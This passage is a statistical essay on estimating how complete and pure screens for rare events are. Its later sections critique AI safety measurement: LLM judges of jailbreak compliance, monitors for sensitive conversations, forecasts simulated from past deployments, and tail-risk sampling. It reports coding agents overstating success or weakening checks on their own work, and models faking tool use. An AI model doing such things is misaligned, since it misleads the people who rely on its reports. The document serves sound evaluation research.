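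Suppose five independent classifiers search for 1,000 relevant documents, of which 500 are easy to find and 500 are hard. Each classifier has a 70 percent chance of finding each easy document and a 20 percent chance of finding each hard one. Together they should find about 835, including about 219 found by exactly one classifier (f₁) and about 169 found by exactly two (f₂). From these counts the estimator gives 114 missed documents, when the true number is 165. It therefore overstates completeness, at 88 percent instead of 83.5 percent.

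That is fairly good for a method that needs no random sample of unread documents. But if the collection also contains 1,000 relevant documents of a kind that none of the classifiers can find, the estimate stays at 88 percent while true completeness falls to 42 percent. Classifiers trained on the same labels are also unlikely to be independent. They tend to find the same documents, which makes f₁ small and the search look nearly finished.

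A stopping rule based on this estimator is therefore useful for showing that a review should continue. If the estimate is high, the true number of missing documents is probably at least as large. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that the review can stop, and a random sample of unread documents is still the better check.

### Video platforms

Unlike a legal review, which ends, a video platform has to keep estimating prevalence as its users upload new material. YouTube does this by importance sampling, described earlier. With uniform sampling, a platform would have to label more than 200,000 videos in each of two months to have an even chance of detecting a rise in prevalence from 0.10 to 0.12 percent between them.

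The weighting depends on scores that can go out of date. A classifier may have scored a video when it was uploaded, before the platform updated the classifier or the video began to attract a different audience. As explained earlier, an old score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Bias arises if an analyst later recalculates the weights from new scores. A violating video that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection should count as 1,000 videos, but it would count as only 50 if its new score implied a chance of 1 in 50.

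When a new kind of violation appears, its videos may have low scores, so reviewers rarely see them. On most days the estimate will leave them out, and it will jump on the day one enters the sample. Rescoring the videos with an updated classifier before each draw reduces this problem if the classifier recognises the new violations.

Videos with no score are a more serious gap. If the audit sample is drawn only from scored videos, recent uploads that have no score yet can't be selected. Suppose they make up a tenth of the population and violate policy at a rate of 0.2 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the rest. Prevalence is then 0.11 percent, but the audit estimate would be 0.10 percent and would leave out 18 percent of the violations. Giving every unscored video a default, nonzero probability of selection would fix this.

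Reusing old labels saves reviewers' time but creates other errors. Last month's sample contains none of this month's uploads. It may also contain violating videos that the platform has since removed, and these should be excluded from an estimate for the present population. If the policy has changed, the labels of the remaining videos may also be wrong. Pooling several weeks of labels makes the estimate steadier, but a rise that lasts one week appears at only a quarter of its size in a four-week average.

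Estimating current prevalence therefore requires new labels on current videos. Pinterest's more recent method gets new labels daily from a language model and has the false-positive problem described earlier.

Even an accurate prevalence figure is not enough to calculate completeness. If a platform removes everything its screen flags, the prevalence of violations among the remaining videos is the screen's elusion. In the running example, the platform would remove 800 violating videos and leave 200 among 998,000, a prevalence of 0.02 percent and a completeness of 80 percent. A platform that received 250 violating videos and removed only 50 would also leave 200 and have nearly the same prevalence, but its screen's completeness would be 20 percent. To calculate completeness, a platform also has to estimate how many of its removals were correct, then divide that number by the total of correct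 removals and violating videos left.

The result also depends on what the platform counts. Prevalence by views, which Pinterest uses, can fall because the screen finds more violations or because it finds the popular ones sooner.

### Who checks the unflagged items

The three settings differ most in how they treat items below the threshold.

| Setting | Unflagged items that people check | How they enter the check |
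|---|---|---|
| SDSS-II | A few dozen confirmed core-collapse supernovae | Brightness and the team's priorities |
| FLEET | 20 low-scoring transients, plus those other groups observed | Other scores, other surveys' candidate lists and astronomers' judgement |
| Confirmation Page | Almost none | Later discovery by other means |
| Legal review | Often about 2,400 unread documents | Random draw |
| Video platform | Videos across the whole range of scores | Weighted random draw |

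Only the last two rows have known inclusion probabilities, so only they let us estimate completeness without modelling how people chose what to check. The random draw in legal review is simple to analyse but, like the 2,000 checks in the running example, it is too small for very rare events. A platform's weighted draw finds more missed events, but mainly those with high scores.

Astronomers have good reason not to sample unflagged transients at random, as lawyers do with documents, because a spectrum of a randomly chosen faint transient will nearly always show something ordinary. But the telescope time needed may be manageable for events as common as superluminous supernovae. If they make up 1.5 percent of transients and FLEET flags a third of them, about 1 percent of unflagged transients are superluminous, and taking spectra of 300 chosen at random would turn up about three. Three would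 give only a rough estimate of completeness, but its uncertainty could be calculated.

Another option, which needs no new spectra, is to reuse surveys that try to take a spectrum of every transient above a certain brightness, whatever its score. One such sample, which Gomez and colleagues used for their event rates, contained 12 Type I superluminous supernovae among 761 supernovae. Running FLEET on those 12 would give a first estimate of its completeness for bright events, provided none of them had been in the training set. Estimating its completeness for faint events would still require new spectra.

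## Rare unsafe behaviour of AI models: what audits and traffic measurements show

Developers measure unsafe behaviour in language models mostly with automated judges, because people can read only a tiny share of the outputs. Published measurements differ widely in how many human labels they use to check the judge and in how they select the outputs to check.

### An accurate judge with impure flags

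In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small language models and tested them with jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to defeat a model's safety training. They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, more than nine million in all. A language model called WildGuard judged whether each response was a refusal. An event here is a response that complies.

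For their first audit, they drew 1,200 responses from 15 models, twelve of their own and three from the research institute Ai2. The sample included responses to jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and harmless requests. They oversampled responses on which WildGuard and a second judge, Qwen3Guard, disagreed, so that these made up 40 percent of the sample. Two of the researchers labelled every response without knowing which model wrote it or how the judge had labelled it. They settled their 227 disagreements by discussion before comparing any label with the judge's.

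After weighting for the unequal draw, the judge's accuracy was 88.0 percent (95 percent interval 85.3 to 90.5), a little below the 90 percent that Chang and colleagues had predicted. Without the weights it was 75.8 percent, because the sample overrepresented hard cases. The weights also made some results sensitive to single labels. Chang and colleagues planned to replace the judge if its accuracy on any one model fell below 75 percent. The lowest weighted accuracy was 78.2 percent, but for each of two models, changing one heavily weighted label would have brought the judge's accuracy below 75 percent.

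Agreement between the judge and the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.517, against a prediction of at least 0.8. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

This kappa appears to be unweighted. Together with the unweighted accuracy of 75.8 percent, it implies a chance agreement of about one half. With that chance agreement, the weighted accuracy would give a kappa of about 0.76, so the judge would have missed this prediction fairly narrowly too.

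Its purity was much worse. On the two sources of jailbreaks, people confirmed only 58 and 60 percent of the responses it flagged as compliance. Completeness on these prompts was at least 90.7 percent for each of the twelve models.

A judge can have good accuracy but poor purity because accuracy counts false flags as a fraction of all responses, while contamination counts them as a fraction of flagged responses only. Suppose a judge reads 100 responses, flags 27, is wrong about 11 of those and misses one event. Its 12 mistakes give an accuracy of 88 percent, but its purity is 16/27, or 59 percent. The overall accuracy also included easier prompts. Accuracy was 84 percent on each of the two jailbreak sources and 91 to 94 percent on the other five.

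Chang and colleagues then audited all 150 models, using 400 new responses to jailbreaks. The published shares give these four cells per 1,000 responses.

| | Judge: complied | Judge: refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: complied | 290 | 7 | 297 |
| People: did not comply | 259 | 444 | 703 |
| Total | 549 | 451 | 1,000 |

Purity is 53 percent (44 to 62), completeness is 98 percent, and the judge's compliance rate is nearly twice the rate people found. Compliance is common here, so rarity does not explain the low purity. The judge wrongly flags 37 percent of the responses that did not comply. With the same error rates, purity would be below 3 percent on a safer model that complied with 1 percent of the same prompts.

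Checking only the cases where two judges disagreed would have missed some of these mistakes. Where WildGuard and Qwen3Guard agreed in the first audit, people still found both wrong 5 to 9 percent of the time.

The human labels are also uncertain. In the second audit, the two annotators disagreed 28 times about whether a response was a refusal or a harmless kind of compliance, and in 27 of them the annotator who had registered the study's predictions chose refusal. If the other annotator was right, the judge's purity is probably somewhat higher than 53 percent.

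### Two ways to correct the rates

Chang and colleagues correct the judged compliance rates by multiplying them by purity, with a separate factor for each source of jailbreaks. This lowers the average compliance rate across the 150 models from 52.8 to 27.8 percent (23.0 to 32.4). They had predicted that both factors would be close to those from the first audit. One changed only from 0.58 to 0.55, but the other fell from 0.60 to 0.48. An operator who reused the old factor for that second source would have overestimated compliance on it by about a quarter.

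The correction is reasonable for the average but doubtful for comparisons between models. Purity normally rises with prevalence, so a model that complies more often should have purer flags. Using one factor for every model assumes that purity is the same for all of them. The Rogan-Gladen estimator instead assumes that completeness and the false-positive rate are the same for every model. With the rates from the table above, the two corrections give quite different results.

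| Judged rate | Multiplied by purity | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 22% |
| 60% | 32% | 38% |

The gap between the two models is about three times as large under the second correction. With only about 16 responses for each of the 25 sets of training data, the audit is too small to show which assumption is closer to the truth. Estimated purity ranged from 1 to 89 percent across those sets, and Chang and colleagues found that sampling error alone could produce a spread that wide. They rightly say that this finding is not evidence that the judge errs equally on all the sets.

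*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) uses the Rogan-Gladen estimator to measure how often 17 language models give authoritarian answers. In one part of the benchmark, models respond in their own words to statements from psychological surveys. Three judges, chosen to reflect different cultural backgrounds, read each answer, and it counts as authoritarian only if all three agree. This rule reduces false flags but lowers completeness, so the correction has to scale the raw rate up further.

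Einwiller and colleagues compute intervals by repeatedly resampling both the models' answers and the human-labelled answers used to estimate the judges' error rates. The estimate is 16.7 percent (interval 7.4 to 35.7) for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 and 79.0 percent (interval 51.6 to 100) for the Russian model GigaChat. Uncertainty about completeness can make intervals this wide. If judges flag 30 percent of answers with no false positives, the true rate is 50 percent at a completeness of 60 percent. But if completeness could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from 37.5 to 75 percent.

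Applying the same two error rates to every model can't change the models' ranking, because it rescales and shifts every score in the same way. The ranking can still be wrong if the judges make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others', as they did in the MMLU-Pro test described earlier.

Another part of the benchmark uses 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political subjects, with a separate judge. Corrected rates are much lower there, at 1.0 and 1.9 percent for two of the four Russian models. Resampling is less reliable at such low rates because, if the labelled answers happen to contain no false flags, none of the resampled sets will either, and the interval will be calculated as if the false-positive rate were exactly zero.

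### One message in ten thousand

OpenAI's detectors for sensitive conversations screen for far rarer events. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages and 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.

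OpenAI explains that its detectors have to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the events. Its announcement gives neither the purity nor the completeness that resulted. Without both, a flagged share can't be turned into a prevalence, because

prevalence = flagged share × purity/completeness.

If 0.01 percent were a raw flagged share, a purity of 80 percent and a completeness of 40 percent would put true prevalence at 0.02 percent. A purity of 40 percent and a completeness of 80 percent would put it at 0.005 percent. The announcement calls its figures initial estimates, which may allow for a fourfold difference between plausible readings, but it gives no intervals.

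The 71 to 77 percent agreement among clinicians doesn't fill this gap, because they rated the model's responses, not whether the user showed signs of illness. Some of that agreement would also be expected by chance. If half of the responses were undesirable, chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

Counting users instead of messages can increase the share of false positives. Suppose a tenth of flagged messages are false, and these false flags make up 0.001 percent of all messages. If they fall at random among users who each send 50 messages a week, and one flagged message is enough to count a user, about 0.05 percent of users will be counted by mistake each week. If the estimated share of users were 0.07 percent, most of those counted would be mistakes, even though 90 percent of the flagged messages were correct. This happens because real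 events cluster in a few people's conversations, while random mistakes are spread across nearly all users. Requiring more than one flagged message per user would remove most of the random mistakes, but not repeated ones, such as those that occur when someone is writing a novel about mental illness.

OpenAI also estimates that an update to its model reduced undesired responses in these conversations by 65 to 80 percent in live traffic. OpenAI uses the written guides that define undesired behaviour both to train the model and to track its performance, so training may have removed detectable failures faster than those the measurement misses. Suppose the measured rate of undesired responses falls from 10 to 3.5 percent, a drop of 65 percent, while the measurement's completeness falls from 80 to 40 percent. The true rate has then fallen from 12.5 to 8.75 percent, a drop of only 30 percent. Clinicians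 could check whether completeness had fallen by reading fresh samples of responses that the automatic check had passed, taken from before and after the update.

### A second check for severe cases only

In 2026, researchers used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions in which coding agents (language models that write and run software) worked for users. They looked for agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their own work. Severe cases of each appeared in just under 2 percent of sessions. Three features of the design affect how to read these figures.

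A second language model reviewed every case that the judge had marked severe, argued against the verdict, and could overturn it. The other sessions had no such review. This kind of check can remove false flags but can't add missed events, so it lowers contamination and can only reduce completeness. As an invented example, suppose 200 of the 8,600 sessions are truly severe, and the judge flags 150 of these and 100 others. If the reviewer then rejects 80 of the false flags and 15 of the true ones, contamination falls from 40% to about 13%, and completeness falls from 75% to 67.5%.

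| | After the judge | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Severe sessions flagged | 150 | 135 |
| Other sessions flagged | 100 | 20 |
| Purity | 60% | 87% |
| Completeness | 75% | 68% |
| Reported rate | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| True rate | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The reported rate is initially higher than the true rate but ends up lower. The researchers especially wanted to avoid false accusations, so this trade-off suited them. They also told the judge to mark a case as severe only when the transcript contained strong evidence, and to mark doubtful cases as not severe, which lowers completeness further. If few false flags remain, the figure of about 2 percent is more likely to be too low than too high.

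One user supplied almost half of the severe cases in which agents weakened checks, possibly because that user's instructions contained unusually explicit rules about review. Sessions from one user share the same project and instructions, so they are not independent. If the rate applied to all 8,600 sessions, there were about 160 severe cases, and the ordinary binomial interval would be 1.6 to 2.2 percent. To allow for the clustering, suppose one user had 80 cases and 80 others had one each. The effective number of independent cases is then about

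160²/(80² + 80 × 1²) ≈ 4.

An estimate based on four events is very uncertain. A second sample of the same size without that user could easily have had half the rate. Sampling more users would reduce this uncertainty far more than sampling more sessions from the same users.

The rate also depends on the denominator. Many coding sessions require no review or test, so the agent has none to weaken. If only a quarter of sessions had such a check, a rate of 2 percent of all sessions would be 8 percent of those where the behaviour was possible. The agents also worked on different, non-random sets of sessions, so their rates can't be compared.

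### Forecasts from old conversations

A developer about to release a model has no live traffic from it to audit. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a way to forecast the rates from conversations with an earlier model:

1. Draw random user messages from recent traffic, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Discard what the old model replied and have the new model write the next response.
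3. Let a judge label each response for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same judge on real traffic and compare.

This addresses concept shift because it labels the new model's own responses instead of reusing labels from the old model's responses. The mix of conversations is still old, so some covariate shift remains, and the simulated conversations may also differ from real ones in technical ways.

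Researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they finalised the forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the held-out production data. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the later rate, where a factor of 2 means half or double that rate.

The simulation predicted rates better than assuming no change from the previous model for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, but its average score was no better, so the test did not support the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate. Many rates had barely changed between releases, which made the assumption of no change hard to beat. Of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation did better for 8.

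The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the later rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. Errors of this size remained, so they came mostly from how the team generated the responses rather than from the change in conversations. With a perfect copy of the production system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

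Researchers outside the company can't sample its traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of public conversations from 2023 and 2024 that participants had agreed to release. They had five OpenAI models respond to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in production.

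| Conversations used | Rates compared | Average error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT traffic | All tracked kinds, three models | 1.75 |
| WildChat | All tracked kinds, three models | 2.44 |
| WildChat | Misaligned actions, five models | 3.6 |
| WildChat, judge without the model's reasoning | Misaligned actions, five models | 4.0 |

The top two rows come from Williams and colleagues and the others from Sheahan and Carroll, who say that some of their figures differ because they tested additional models. Forecasts that are off by an average factor of 3 or 4 are accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, but not to show whether a new model is twice as unsafe as the old one. Individual forecasts could be much further off, since the range that contained 95 percent of them extended to a factor of about 11.

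For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agentic work, such as lying about the use of tools, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. This figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6 in the table, which covers eight kinds, including these six. An error factor is never below 1, so a ratio of 37 would put the average for the six at 37 or more, which is too high to fit an overall average of 3.6. A few forecasts with almost no observed cases may dominate the larger figure, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Larger errors for agentic work are still to be expected, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages and few involve tools, and weighting can't make up for this lack of overlap.

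### When one judge scores both sides

Both comparisons use judges built on GPT-5 for the forecast and for production. Williams and colleagues say that their judges "have been validated but may be imperfect". Errors common to both sides could make a forecast look better than it is, for example by obscuring the difference between a true misbehaviour rate of 1 per 100,000 in the simulation and 10 per 100,000 in production.

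| Rates per 100,000 | Simulation | Production | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Judge with 80% completeness and no false flags | 0.8 | 8 | 10 |
| Same judge with 30 false flags per 100,000 | 30.8 | 38 | 1.2 |
| Judge with 10% completeness and no false flags | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

False flags add the same amount to both rates and hide nearly all of the error. Missed events leave the error factor unchanged but make both rates far too low, and comparing them does not reveal this. The comparison therefore tests whether the simulated conversations resemble real ones, not whether the judge is accurate.

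Across 60 combinations of model release and kind of misbehaviour, the correlation between forecast and production rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Shared errors could account for some of this. If the judge for one kind of misbehaviour flags too readily and the judge for another flags too rarely, the first rate will be too high in both the forecast and production, and the second will be too low in both. A judge that flags something harmless in a new model's style could also make a forecast of a rising rate appear correct.

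The calculator-hacking result limits how often the judge can have raised false flags. The flagged share includes any false flags, so the judge wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of the simulated GPT-5.4 responses for calculator hacking, apart from sampling error. This limit does not carry over to the other 19 kinds of misbehaviour, because each has its own judging instructions.

In one test, Sheahan and Carroll had the forecasts judged without access to the model's reasoning, so the judge had less information than the tracked measurements normally use. The average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, which is mildly reassuring, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. However, the judge was still the same model and could have had most of the same tendencies. They also ranked 15 models from four companies with an OpenAI judge and found almost the same order with another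 OpenAI model, o3, as judge. They acknowledge that a judge may favour models from its own company, so both judges could have favoured OpenAI's models.

Chang and colleagues had found that two models built on the same pretraining run comply with much the same jailbreaks. The judge's errors could have created this similarity, because such models write nearly identical responses and a judge that misreads one will probably misread the other. To test this, they labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. The correlation between models from the same run was higher than between models from different runs, by 0.156 using the human labels and 0.203 using the judge's. The interval for the human figure excludes zero, so the judge's errors don't explain all of the similarity. But the interval for how much the judge exaggerates the effect runs from −0.060 to 0.157, so with this many labels an exaggeration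 as large as the effect itself remains possible.

A similar check of the deployment forecasts would take fairly little work. In the third row of the table above, purity is 2.6 percent in the simulation and 21 percent in production. If clinicians or other experts read 200 flagged responses from each, they would find about 5 real cases in the simulation and 42 in production, which would make the hidden difference obvious. This check would not reveal events that the screen missed.

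### Failures too rare to sample

A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a model's outputs. A language model's outputs are partly random, so a single prompt can produce one harmful answer among thousands of harmless ones.

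The first measurement used brute force on 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the likeliest word at each step, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random responses to each request, at least one response was harmful for 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

The count of requests with at least one harmful response is very sensitive to the judge's false positives. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag something for 63 percent of the requests even if no response was harmful. If the false-positive rate were the same for every request, it could be no higher than about 1 in 50,000, or the judge would have flagged more of Olmo's requests. That would explain at most about 18 of the 74 points for Llama. The rate might be higher on Llama's responses, however,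 so the argument isn't conclusive.

To avoid drawing 10,000 responses for every prompt, Angell and colleagues make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and sample from the copy. If the original model gives a response x with probability p(x) and the copy gives it with probability q(x), the estimated chance of a harmful answer from k samples is

(1/k) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x),

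where h(x) is 1 if the judge calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling again, with q(x) in the role of the selection probability. A response that the copy gives a thousand times as often as the original counts for one thousandth. To ensure that the copy can produce every response that the original can, they can blend the copy's word probabilities with the original's or hand over to the original after the first few words. They choose the settings on a tenth of the prompts.

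The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 draws would have only a 5 percent chance of including such an event.

The brute-force figures are only a rough standard for probabilities this low. With 10,000 samples, a probability of 1 in 10,000 produces one harmful response on average. The comparison also leaves out prompts for which brute force found no harmful responses. If a prompt's true probability is 1 in 100,000, 10,000 samples include a harmful response about one time in ten, and the resulting estimate is then at least ten times too high. Some of the published estimates are around one in a million or far lower, which is too low for 10,000 samples to confirm.

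The copy also has to be more prone to every kind of failure being measured. Suppose a prompt leads to two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the copy makes the first kind common but leaves the second just as rare. In 95 percent of runs with 500 samples, the second kind never appears, so the estimate is half the true value and the results don't reveal the error.

Efficient sampling also does not correct the judge's errors. The formula estimates how often the judge would label the original model's responses harmful, including false flags. If the true probability of a harmful response is 1 in 10,000, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 raises the estimate by about 10 percent. Showing that the false-positive rate is no higher than that would take about 300,000 harmless responses without a false flag, by the rule of three.

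Angell and colleagues list other limits. Building the copy requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside auditors of commercial models usually don't have. The experiments used small sets of fixed prompts, single responses rather than conversations, and models that don't reason at length before answering.

The results also depend on exact wording. When another language model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, the estimated probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million for the original wording and 19 percent for the worst rewording. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond when people phrase the same request differently.

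Researchers can use a larger set of prompts to forecast a model's behaviour on new ones. If F(t) is the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30 percent of their reworded requests and predicted the rest well. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests had versions in both parts. Their test therefore shows that the method can predict new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting new requests.

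### New models and new kinds of failure

A new version of a model can change both how often it fails and which failures the judge detects. One of the purity factors fell from 0.60 to 0.48 between two sets of small models with the same architecture and safety training. Commercial releases differ from one another much more than these two sets do.

Retraining a model can change how it fails, even when the data is the same. Chang and colleagues measured how closely two models agree about which jailbreaks work, after correcting for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.984 when the models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their later training examples. It was 0.811 when they had separate pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data differed too. The most effective type of jailbreak against one model was also the most effective against the other in 67 percent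 of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27 percent of pairs with separate runs on the same data.

The prompts on which an old model failed are a poor sample for auditing a new one. OpenAI's standard tests include a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues used this set to predict whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common after a release. Among rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the predicted direction was correct 54 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. Predictions from simulation on randomly drawn conversations were correct 92 percent of the time.

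Judges may also miss a failure that nobody has yet defined, because their instructions do not cover it. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a judge with instructions for the older categories could have passed every instance. Williams and colleagues ran an automated search for unfamiliar misbehaviour over simulated GPT-5.1 responses and report that it would have found the problem before release. They call this limited evidence of the search's sensitivity, because it concerns one relatively common behaviour. For GPT-5.4 the search found nothing new in production, and they had set the smallest rate it should detect at about 0.003 percent. That limit assumes that the search detects the failures in the responses it examines. If it detected only a fifth of the cases of some new failure, the limit for that failure would be about 0.015 percent.

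People can look for failures the judges missed by reading a random sample of the responses the judges passed. If missed failures occurred at the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4's traffic, 35.2 per 100,000, a sample of about 8,500 responses would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Readers who noticed only half of the failures would need about 17,000 for the same chance of finding one. A large company could feasibly read that many at each major release, but a failure that occurs once in ten million responses would require 30 million. Readers should also be free to report anything that seems wrong, because if they check only for known failures, they will miss new kinds as the judges did.
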